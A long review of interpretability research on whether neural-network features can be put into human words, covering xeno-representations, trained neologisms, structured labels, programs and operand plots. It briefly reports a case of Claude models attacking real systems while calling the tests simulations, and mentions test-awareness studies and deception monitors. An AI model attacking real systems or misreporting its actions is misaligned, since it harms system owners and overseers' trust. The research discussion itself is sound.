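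They also imagine moving a model's activations gradually from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can't prove about themselves. If A and B are the two representations, then

(1 − α)A + αB

gives a point between them for every α from 0 to 1, with the halfway point at α = 0.5. People have words for what lies between love and hate, such as ambivalence, but not for what lies between love and a theorem. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, the formula gives a midpoint for any two lists of numbers, so the midpoint's existence means nothing by itself. It would matter only if the model used that region in some consistent way, and they don't report an experiment showing that any model does.

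Adequacy is also partly a matter of degree, because how accurate a description has to be depends on its purpose. If an adequate concept has to predict a feature's exact strength on every token, even a feature for violins could end up in X, because the label "violins" leaves out the feature's weak response to bows. "Expectation violation" may be adequate if a rough approximation is enough, and X may then shrink to nothing. The boundary between H and X therefore depends on the level of accuracy required and on how much teaching people may have before they take the test. Once both are chosen, experiments could test a claim of "no adequate concept".

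### Pointing to a feature without understanding it

The proposal's distinction between designating a representation and interpreting it is more useful. Designating a representation means specifying which one is under study, for instance by giving its coordinates or a procedure that finds it, while interpreting it means saying in human concepts what distinction it makes. Researchers often do both at once, as when they find a direction and call it "refusal". But they could also locate a feature, measure when it is active and record what happens when they change it without knowing what it represents.

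Philosophers have noticed the same gap. Hofweber imagines aliens who lend people one of their own predicates, "is wallereanesfsa", for a property that no human could otherwise pick out. People could then use the word to say something true about an object, perhaps without understanding it. If borrowing names in this way counted as expressing things, and people could do it for everything, including whole facts, then nothing would be ineffable. Hofweber thinks this would be a shallow victory. Specifying a feature by its weights is a similarly shallow answer to Pierucci and colleagues, who never denied that people can refer to the feature.

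Hofweber proposes a stricter standard, the incommunicability test. A truth is beyond people in principle if a being that grasped it and had mastered human language still couldn't communicate it. Language models write fluent English, but a model's failure to explain one of its features might only mean that it has poor access to its own activations. Pierucci and colleagues therefore imagine a model with complete access that tries to report everything relevant. It could list the inputs that activate the feature, the representations most similar to it and the effects of changing it, but they think this still might not amount to a translation. They expect the same limit to apply to methods for putting internal states into words, such as natural language autoencoders and the J-space. However, people often learn new concepts from examples, comparisons and effects, so such a report might well teach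 them the feature's concept.

Designation is enough for some practical purposes. A developer could monitor or suppress a feature that reliably came before harmful actions, without knowing what it meant. Pierucci and colleagues think control may sometimes have to come before understanding. But someone who knows only a feature's past effects has little basis for predicting what it will do in a new situation.

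### How to recognise a candidate

Since nobody can search for a concept they don't have, Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model's side. A candidate for a xeno-representation should meet three criteria:

- **Reproducible:** researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
- **Causally relevant:** changing it has consistent effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
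- **Semantically unstable:** the available methods of interpretation give weak or varying accounts of it, while the structure itself stays the same.

To test for causal relevance, researchers set the candidate's value and measure some outcome Y. If Z is the candidate's value, they check whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that they changed the model's internal state themselves and didn't just wait for the value to occur. Y can be as ordinary as whether the model refuses a request, or as odd as whether the first and fifteenth words of its answer both contain the letter "a", provided that researchers define it precisely. They should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, because any large enough disturbance alters a model's behaviour. They should also confirm the effect on new data, since someone who tries thousands of features and outcomes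 will find striking coincidences.

These precautions address a difficulty with the more usual definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, require that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that inserting it into another input can make the model mistake that input for one with the property. Researchers have to know what the property is to check these conditions, whereas they can check Pierucci and colleagues' first two criteria by identifying only a structure and its effects.

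The requirement of semantic instability is much weaker, because it depends on today's explainers failing. A mixed feature, such as one that responds to both rivers and closing brackets, could easily pass all three tests. An explainer would label it "rivers" or "brackets" depending on which passages it saw, so the labels would vary while the feature stayed the same. Researchers would have to rule out mixtures separately. Pierucci and colleagues say that a candidate is stronger if independent methods recover related structure. That would help, because a different method might split a mixture into its parts.

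Even a candidate that survived would remain provisional. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. A feature stays in X only while every attempt to describe it has failed, so one good description is enough to move it to H. Trying to teach the concept to people would be especially informative, but the three criteria don't require it.

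No member of X appears to have been confirmed yet, but the paper dates only from September 2026, so researchers have had little time to look. The paper sets out a research programme and describes its own examples as hypothetical. It also discusses a real case from 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during misconfigured security tests while describing the tests as simulations, but it warns against treating this as evidence of a xeno-representation. The closest existing evidence comes from earlier work on chess concepts and on the features behind adversarial examples.

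## The view that people and machines need new words

Researchers can name a feature even if it matches no human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that they should, and that understanding AI will require a growing number of such names. While Pierucci and colleagues worry about one class of untranslatable features, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are wary of nearly every familiar label, because they expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even when the two look alike.

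### Why a familiar word can mislead

In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think the label is reasonable at first glance but invites confirmation bias. Researchers like to find human-like things in networks, and once they have called a unit "sentiment", they have little reason to look for ways it differs from what people mean by the word. The three would instead write "sentiment-M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out what the unit tracks.

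Suppose the unit were strongly active on "not a good film" because of the word "good". Someone who knew it as "sentiment" would expect a low value there and might never check, whereas the name "sentiment-M" would not create that expectation.

However, a new name can also mislead, by implying that the unit tracks something unfamiliar when it tracks sentiment just as people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that replacing a human metaphor with a machine one brings in new assumptions, and suggests that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. By that standard, researchers should coin a word after they find a systematic difference, whereas Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would coin it beforehand.

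They also think words encourage a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would hardly ever apply, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. Words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll" and "vibe", fall in between. A complete record of a network's calculations is also too detailed. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that hasn't been enough to understand the worm.

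Finally, people can combine a new word with words they already know. Suppose "good-M" describes whatever answers a model rates as good, and differs from people's idea of "good" only in favouring long answers. A user could then ask for an answer that is good-M but short.

### Will scale close the gap, and do existing words suffice?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that some differences between human and machine concepts look permanent, even if further scaling continues the progress that took models from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and code in a few years. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can change a model's answer drastically, and people have no way of reasoning about why. The researchers add that systems such as AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, already outperform people at some tasks, and that more capable systems will probably widen the gap.

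These replies make convergence less certain but don't rule it out. A model might react erratically because its training left it fragile, without using any concept that people lack. Superhuman performance can also come from applying familiar concepts faster, as a pocket calculator does. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current systems inherit their concepts from their training data and that none extends its own vocabulary. Even so, a network could pick up a pattern from human writing that no human has noticed. People can also learn machine concepts, as grandmasters did when researchers taught them concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

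The other main objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can replace a missing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that natural language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps only at great length, but they reply that such descriptions are too clumsy to use. People with no word for "house" would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

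This concession makes their position much weaker than their paper's title. If a long description always exists, people *can* understand AI using their existing vocabulary, only slowly and awkwardly. Their disagreement with those who think ordinary language is enough is then mostly about convenience. But convenience matters a lot here, because a sentence relating five features that each needed a 60-word description would run to over 300 words, and few people could follow an argument made of such sentences.

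For a language model, a single word can work better than a definition. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, gave models three worked examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 only when two bits differ, and asked them to apply it to new sequences of bits. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially more than adding a description of the rule. But for the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the word nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent writing, so Berthon and colleagues concluded that models had too little exposure to "XNOR" to learn much from it. A new word is therefore of little use to a model until it has had enough exposure to the word.

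### Training a word into a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way of providing that exposure and tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. It works as follows:

1. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers with which a token enters the network, starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They used "accurate" for some concepts and "single" for others.
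2. They freeze the rest of the model, so that training can change only the new embedding.
3. They take 700 questions, add "Give me a ~concept answer" to each (where "~concept" is the new word), and collect three answers per question that show the concept. Each is paired with an ordinary answer for contrast.
4. They adjust the embedding so that the model gives the concept answers a higher probability.
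5. They ask the model what the word means, a step they call self-verbalization.
6. They put the resulting description into the prompt in place of the new word and measure whether it has the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

Step 4 minimises the quantity

L = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc),

where c is how much the log-probability of the concept answer has risen since training began, r is the same for the ordinary answer, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The first term falls as the concept answer gains on the ordinary one. The second is there because the model could satisfy the first by making both answers less likely, as long as the ordinary one dropped further.

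Hewitt and colleagues scored each prompt by what share it closed of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. Asking for a "statement" answer brought the average down to 7.0, which closed (42.9 − 7.0)/(42.9 − 1.2) = 86% of the gap.

| Target behaviour | New word | Description | First synonym |
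|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words clearly work as instructions, except for the one that asks for long answers. The descriptions do nearly as well, which is more surprising because nobody trained Gemma to describe the words. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a more powerful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into the instruction that Hewitt and colleagues tested. The 83% therefore measures how much useful information the two models could extract together. The synonyms, which came from Gemma alone, did much worse.

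Stronger models may also not need a trained embedding. When Hewitt and colleagues instead put ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed an average of 96% of the gap across five of the concepts, while Gemma closed 46%.

### When the description fails

The low score for "like" is the most informative result in the table. To produce the training answers, Hewitt and colleagues told a model to use the word "like" as much as possible. The new word captured this behaviour, raising the share of "like" from 0.3% of words to about 9%. But the description called for a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone, short sentences, and fillers such as "like" and "you know?" Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini mentioned "like" only because the word appeared so often in Gemma's answers to the questionnaire, not because of anything Gemma had stated about its behaviour.

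So Gemma learned a concept that fits in one short English sentence, used it correctly, and still couldn't explain it. A concept that English couldn't express would have produced the same low score, so a failed description doesn't by itself show that a concept is inexpressible. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says nobody yet knows when self-verbalization works, and asks whether it is less likely for concepts that aren't tied to particular words. The "like" concept is tied to a word as closely as a concept can be, so Gemma's failure to explain it suggests that such a tie isn't enough for self-verbalization to work.

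The word each embedding started from is a likely source of error. The embedding for the "like" word started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". In these cases the synonyms seem to reflect the starting word more than what the embedding had learned.

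A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description either. The training answers for the "wrong answers" concept were meant to be factually wrong or otherwise flawed. The description was instead an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage fully. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. A person who read the description would expect nonsense rather than a plausible falsehood. If scores were capped at 100%, the average for descriptions would be 78%.

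Correct words can also score badly. One of Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word was "lengthy", which is about as good a translation as English offers, but asking for a "lengthy" answer closed just 13% of the gap. Plug-in evaluation measures a phrase's effect on a model, which is often related to what a person would understand from the phrase but isn't the same thing.

### A "lack" answer

The best-known result of the work comes from the same difference between people and models. After training a word to produce single-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply gave the word a made-up Ancient Greek origin meaning "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". "Lack" looked like a mistake, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the mean length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about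 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than the names of three ingredients and the word "Repeat". The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning that they look odd or unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* suggests that "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking Gemma directly for a single sentence doesn't produce such a terse tone. If so, the learned word captured something about the training answers besides their length, and the label the researchers chose in advance didn't cover it. This is a small example of the problem that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe with the sentiment neuron.

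"Lack" isn't an example of a concept without an English equivalent, though, because the post uses an English word, "terse", for the same concept. Nor is "lack" the most effective synonym, since "statement" shortened the answers more and is much easier to understand. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" is one with things left out. The effect does depend on the noun, since some nouns did nothing (asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences). The transfer to Gemini is intriguing, but Google developed both models, and similar training could explain it.

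### Later experiments

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B, a small model from another company. They trained one word for answers of under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. The first word closed 95.5% of the gap and the second 69.2%, compared with 94.8% and 85.7% for plain English instructions, so a new word had no clear advantage for these concepts. Mistral gave more sensible synonyms than Gemma, with "brief" and "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" and "uncomplicated" for the second. Both embeddings had started from "general", so these synonyms can't have come from the starting word.

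Mistral also produced words that don't exist, including "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues explain these words as failed attempts to produce the new token itself, rather than as a vocabulary the model invented. In their account, Mistral garbled the token because it had rarely encountered it in an answer.

New words are supposed to combine with the rest of language, and the evidence that they do is mixed. When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one prompt, the score for the schoolchildren concept fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues found that prompts with two new words averaged 52% when the words were trained on a single form of request, and 76% when they were trained on many. Berthon and colleagues successfully combined tokens that they had trained separately, each on one skill mixed with many others.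 In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a model with trained embeddings for the invented noun "wug" and its plural usually produced the right form after words such as "one" and "three". A new embedding can work as a fairly normal word, but it seems to need varied training.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) provides the hardest test so far of whether a model can explain a word it has learned. Its main aim was to tie harmful behaviour to a word that users can't type, but pilot runs on two small Qwen models also tested whether the model could use a new word to recognise and compare examples of its concept. Words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ~concept answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Hewitt and colleagues trained their original words this way, so those words may steer a model that can't recognise examples of the concept.

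Africa and Holmes then trained words with direct questions, such as whether a given answer contained the concept, on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. One word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. All three models could recognise and compare examples of it with at least 93% accuracy. Asked for a one-word meaning or synonym, they did far worse:

- **Qwen** answered "imbalance" most often, though "risky", "careless" and "negligence" also appeared.
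- **Gemma** mostly gave verbs such as "understand", "lied" and "succeed".
- **OLMo** answered "entity", "object" and "thing", and its embedding had started as a copy of "thing".

A one-word answer is a stricter test than a paragraph, and the models might have done better with a longer description. Still, the result resembles the "like" case, in much larger models. The concept is easy to state in English, and the models could recognise it almost perfectly but could hardly name it. When the word was used alone as an instruction, before any harmful training, it made reckless answers only slightly more likely on Qwen and no more likely on Gemma, while an English instruction had a large effect. A model can learn to recognise a concept, act on it or explain it without learning to do the other two.

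### Does a new word help people understand?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that a new word only designates a concept, in Pierucci and colleagues' terms, and that interpreting it takes further work. They think a new word succeeds only if it names something just beyond what people understand, but close enough for them to learn with help.

One of their early experiments suggests how this learning could go. They had Gemma score its own answers to a set of questions, and trained the word "good-M" on the contrast between its highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. Answers to requests for an "extremely good-M" response later averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, against 3.2 for "extremely not good-M". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good-M, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. A person could have found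 this pattern by reading the scored answers. But the word also lets people produce new examples on demand, including extreme and negated ones, and test their guesses about what it means, which is an advantage over a fixed list of passages on which a feature is active.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a harder concept, answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. With this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples in the prompt. Of all the concepts in these experiments, this is probably the closest to a purely machine concept. One English sentence can define it, but that definition gives a reader almost no idea which of two answers would qualify, and Gemma's success with the word doesn't help the reader tell. To find out whether people can learn such a concept, researchers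 would have to let them practise with the word and then ask them to pick the more probable answer in pairs they hadn't seen.

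## The view that features need notations other than prose

A coined word such as "good-M" lets people refer to a concept, but they still have to learn what it covers, and most researchers have used English sentences to explain that. The fourth view is that these sentences are the problem. English phrases are vague, they can bring in associations unrelated to the feature, and nobody can run them to check whether they are right. A feature that no short phrase captures might still make sense as a formal pattern, a program or a picture.

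### Structured label languages

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for labeling features. It resembles regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns of characters, but some of its patterns depend on meaning.

| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
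| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | Color words in political text, such as "Green" in "Green Party" |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

Patterns written side by side must occur in that order, and a vertical bar between two patterns means "or".

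One GPT-2 feature is active on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its prose label included a remark that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. The label in the structured language, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, means any form of "expect" followed by "to", and it improves on the prose label by omitting that remark. The feature was highly active on a sentence that only mentioned the phrase "expected to", though someone who had read the prose label guessed it would be inactive because nobody in the sentence was anticipating anything. The feature seems to track just the two words, and the prose label had added a familiar idea to them.

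Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B in the structured language and in two styles of prose. For one prose style, GPT-4o-mini received a list of tokens with the feature's activity on each, as in Bills and colleagues' method. For the other, it received ordinary text with the active tokens marked.

| | Structured label | Prose from token lists | Prose from marked text |
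|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Same label from different samples of a feature's passages | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

They describe the structured labels as about as accurate as prose, but the statistical support for this is uneven. They used six measures of accuracy on three sets of features. They confirmed that structured labels were at most 5% worse than prose on clarity for all three sets, but confirmed this for only two of the fifteen combinations of the other measures and sets. The structured labels beat the token-list prose on several measures.

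In a further study, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote phrases that should or shouldn't activate each feature. They did at least as well with structured labels as with prose labels on 9 of 12 features. But Boggust and colleagues had picked features with accurate labels in both notations, so the study couldn't show whether the structured language helps with features that prose fails to describe.

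There are reasons to doubt that the grammar would work for features with no human equivalent. Boggust and colleagues developed it by looking through thousands of features and adding parts for the patterns they recognised. A field in the grammar also needs an English name, which a feature that matches no human category doesn't have. For a feature that mixed many concepts, the explainer produced a long string of alternatives, including "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket. This makes the failure obvious, whereas a vague phrase might have hidden it.

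The grammar also cannot express how strongly a feature responds. The feature that responds four times as strongly to violins as to their bows would get a label that lists the two as alternatives, without showing the difference.

### Programs

A program can include the strengths. This one reproduces the violin feature's activity on "the old violin bow broke":

```
def activity(word, previous_word):
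    if word == "violin":
        return 8
    if word == "bow" and previous_word == "violin":
        return 2
    return 0
```

Researchers test such a description by running it on new text and comparing its output with the real activity. They don't need a scoring model to interpret the description.

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, tested how well language models could write descriptions of this kind. They built more than 2,000 functions whose rules they knew, and let a model run each one on inputs of its choice. The model then described the function in English and, if the function worked on numbers or strings of letters, in Python too. For a numeric function f, they counted a program g as successful if

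E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128, where E means the average over test inputs. For a string function, the program had to give exactly the right outputs on ten test inputs. To score an English description, they had another model use it to choose the function's real behaviour from three examples.

GPT-4, the best model Schwettmann and colleagues tried, wrote successful code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its English descriptions of the string functions scored 82%. Models have become much better at programming since then, but the contrast is still useful because both string scores are for the same functions. Schwettmann and colleagues point out that the English test is more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong descriptions. For example, "Reverses the word and changes a letter" doesn't specify which letter changes, but it may be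 enough to pick out the right example from three.

A program can also be wrong and still pass. One function stays near 9.7 until x is about 5, then drops to 0.7. GPT-4's program put the drop between −6 and 0, even though GPT-4 had measured 8.05 at x = 5. With evenly spaced test points, the program's error comes to about 0.04, well under the limit. But anyone who plots the two functions together can see where they differ, which is much harder when the description is a sentence saying that the value falls.

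Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, have since applied the idea to real language models. They studied attention heads, the components that control how much information each token receives from other tokens. For a given text, a head's attention pattern is a table of weights in which every row adds up to 1. Their method works as follows:

1. They record a head's patterns on simple stories and summarise the largest weights in a prompt.
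2. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone, and revises it once after seeing its best and worst predictions.
3. They compare the two patterns weight by weight, and divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If the real weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.
4. They insert the best program into the network in place of the head's own pattern and measure how much worse the network performs.

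The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16%. Scores on question-answering tests held up until the researchers had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

Like Bills and colleagues' ablation scoring, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it has limits. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written by Claude for a different head, so much of the fit came from searching a large library. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, and a network can often do without them. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, although in GPT-2 and Llama replacement raised perplexity less than deletion at every level. The programs also reproduce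 only where a head gets its information, while the network's own weights still determine what information it passes on.

### Operand plots

Short phrases are especially poor at describing how a feature responds to numbers. In 2025, researchers used operand plots to study features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. An operand plot is a grid with a square for every pair of numbers a and b from 0 to 99. The shade of each square shows how active a feature is when the network reaches the equals sign in "a+b=". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already plotted the activity of individual neurons in a similar way and classified the neurons by simple rules, such as responding when the result falls within a certain range.

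When a feature's responses to 10,000 additions are plotted on a grid, a horizontal or vertical stripe means the feature depends on only one of the numbers, and a diagonal stripe means it depends on their sum. Dots that repeat every ten squares mean it depends on the final digits. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the approximate size of the answer while others compute its last digit, 5. One of the features that track size is labeled "the sum is near 92". The label doesn't specify how near, but the plot shows the response to every addition in the grid, including the width of the band and any gaps or stray responses.

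The shape can also give a clue to how the network computes a feature. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from a to a contribution from b and is active if the total is positive. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 then have the same combined value as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs have 1 and 2 in first position and 3 and 4 in second. So if the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. A feature computed this way can't respond to every sum of 5 and no others, so a clean diagonal stripe suggests that earlier features have already combined the two numbers. The label "the sum is 5" wouldn't be enough to show this, since an explainer might give it to a feature that also responds to 1+3.

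But a plot shows a feature's activity only on the inputs its axes represent. Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it is also active in some academic citations. One of them cites volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The feature helps the model predict that volume 36 dates from 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. A plot of additions would not have revealed this use. Researchers discovered it by reading passages of text, as they would to write an ordinary label.

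### Are these notations just words in disguise?

People still explain all of these notations in words. `[:field color:]` contains an English noun, and somebody has to judge which words belong in the field. Hayes and colleagues gave Claude software for grammatical analysis, so a program that looks for the subject of a verb relies on a human category. They also grouped the finished programs by their docstrings, the short English comments that explain what a function does. If somebody can paraphrase a program in English, then English can express the same thing.

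This objection seems right about what prose can express. Even an operand plot is a list of 10,000 numbers that someone could read aloud. The formulas that researchers use for features shaped like circles and helices could be read aloud too. These notations are useful because they are shorter and more precise than prose.

Precision still matters, because readers fill the gaps in a vague sentence with concepts they already have, as happened with "expected to". A condition such as "a leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 10" has no such gap. Hayes and colleagues warn that heads in the same docstring category may behave quite differently, so their categories reintroduce the problem.

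A better notation can therefore help with a feature that has no *short* English description. It may help little with a feature that people could understand only after training, or could not understand at all, because a program can predict a feature perfectly and still be unreadable.

### Prediction and control without a readable account

On the most radical version of this view, an unreadable program is good enough. Developers want to know what a model will do and to be able to change it, and a readable account is useful only insofar as it helps them do that.

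Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved some way in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to research it can check on measurable tasks. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or steering it by adding a direction to its activations, and designing new methods only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team also recommends reading a model's written reasoning, but complete understanding is no longer its goal.

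*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge their understanding of a model partly by whether they can predict its behaviour in new conditions. Its experiments used many small networks that all performed perfectly on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data, and tested whether their internal activity on the familiar data could predict the difference. Certain attention heads were associated with networks that followed a particular rule, yet some types of these heads suppressed the rule. Someone could therefore have used the heads to predict the behaviour while being wrong about what the heads did.

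A readable account of a feature can sound right without helping anyone predict what the model will do. *Pando* (2026) warns that evaluations may reward such accounts. It therefore tests interpretability methods on models trained to follow a known decision tree, and credits a method only if it helps researchers predict new behaviour better than they could without looking inside the model.

Without a readable account of a feature, it is harder to tell whether the feature matters. Suppose a developer could block certain transfers of money by suppressing a feature that nobody had interpreted. Somebody would still have to decide whether the transfers were thefts or ordinary payments, using human concepts such as consent and ownership. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise defines an action as a decision that people make in response to what they have learned about a model.

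People also have to choose what to predict. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by their effect on a chosen measure, and a commenter on the Google DeepMind post argues that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful. This choice is harder for unfamiliar features, since a monitor trained to predict deception could easily miss a feature that is dangerous for a reason nobody has thought of.

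## Whether every concept can be expressed in a human language

Programs and plots can be more precise than prose, but that doesn't settle whether some concepts are impossible to put into words at all. Philosophers and linguists have argued about this for decades, mostly with human speakers or imagined aliens in mind. Their arguments usually assume that somebody has a thought and wants to express it, but a feature of a neural network has no such speaker.

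### Effability, translatability and expressibility

The American philosophers John Searle and Jerrold Katz proposed versions of the claim that every concept can be expressed in a human language. Searle proposed one in 1969, and Katz proposed two in the 1970s. *Universals in semantics* (von Fintel and Matthewson, 2008) quotes both of Katz's versions in full, and *Can We Say What We Mean?* (Navarro-Reyes, 2009) examines Searle's in detail.

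- **Effability (Katz):** "Every proposition is the sense of some sentence in each natural language."
- **Translatability (Katz):** for any sentence of one natural language and any meaning it has, every other natural language has at least one sentence with that meaning.
- **Expressibility (Searle):** whenever a speaker means something, there could be an expression that expresses it exactly. In short, "whatever can be meant can be said".

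A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that snow is white, and a sentence's sense is its meaning. A feature is more like a single concept than a whole statement. But a language that can state that a passage has some property can presumably describe that property, so effability would cover concepts too.

Effability, the claim that every language has a sentence for every proposition, implies translatability, the claim that each language can express whatever the others can. The reverse doesn't hold, as Enos (2022) explains in *Philosophy and Translatability*. Human languages could translate into one another perfectly even if none of them could express a particular proposition. So perfect translation between them wouldn't prove that English can express everything a machine represents.

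According to Enos, Katz took "every proposition" to include every thought that it is possible to think, and he held that creatures cleverer than humans could use English to express propositions that no human could grasp. If he was right, English might have a sentence for a machine's concept, but no human would understand the sentence. Effability in that sense would be of little use to someone trying to interpret a network.

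Searle thought his principle held in theory but not always in practice. A speaker may not know the right words, or the language may not have them yet, but the speaker can learn and the language can grow. When the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a "jungle language" that had no translation for "neutrinos lack mass", Katz replied that this was only a temporary gap in vocabulary, which the speakers could fill by coining words. Enos gives real examples from the linguist Roman Jakobson. Writers in Chukchee, a language of north-eastern Siberia, rendered "screw" as "rotating nail" and "chalk" as "writing soap".

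Allowing new words makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative, because people can use a word without understanding it, as in Hofweber's example of a predicate borrowed from aliens. Enos argues that translatability is not a well-posed question, largely because nobody can specify exactly what belongs to a language that keeps changing. For labels, a more useful question is whether people could learn a new word's meaning from words they already know, from examples, or from both.

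The requirement to express a thought *exactly* causes another problem, which Searle himself helped to reveal. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes that the steak won't arrive encased in concrete. Adding that to the order wouldn't make it complete, because there are indefinitely many such assumptions and every addition depends on more of them. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, argues that this conflicts with the most natural reading of Searle's principle, which makes the principle equivalent to Katz's effability thesis. On a weaker reading, people can always say directly what they would otherwise only imply, but listeners still need shared background knowledge to understand them. *You can say what you think* defends the similarly moderate conclusion that people can generally express their thoughts even if no sentence fully encodes a proposition.

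Feature labels also depend on shared background. Searle's example is "cut", which involves one sort of action with grass and another with cake. Someone who stabs the lawn with a knife hasn't cut the grass, so the label "cutting" would mislead readers if the feature were also active on the stabbed lawn. A short phrase can convey a lot between people because they make the same assumptions, but a network's features might not reflect those assumptions.

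### Translation between human languages

Katz thought everyday experience supported effability, since people nearly always find the words they need and blame themselves when they don't. According to Enos, the linguist Edward Keenan replied that nobody can tell whether the speaker or the language is at fault. Evidence from translation is easier to check. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024), a university blog post, holds that a single counterexample would refute effability and that every attempt to find one has failed.

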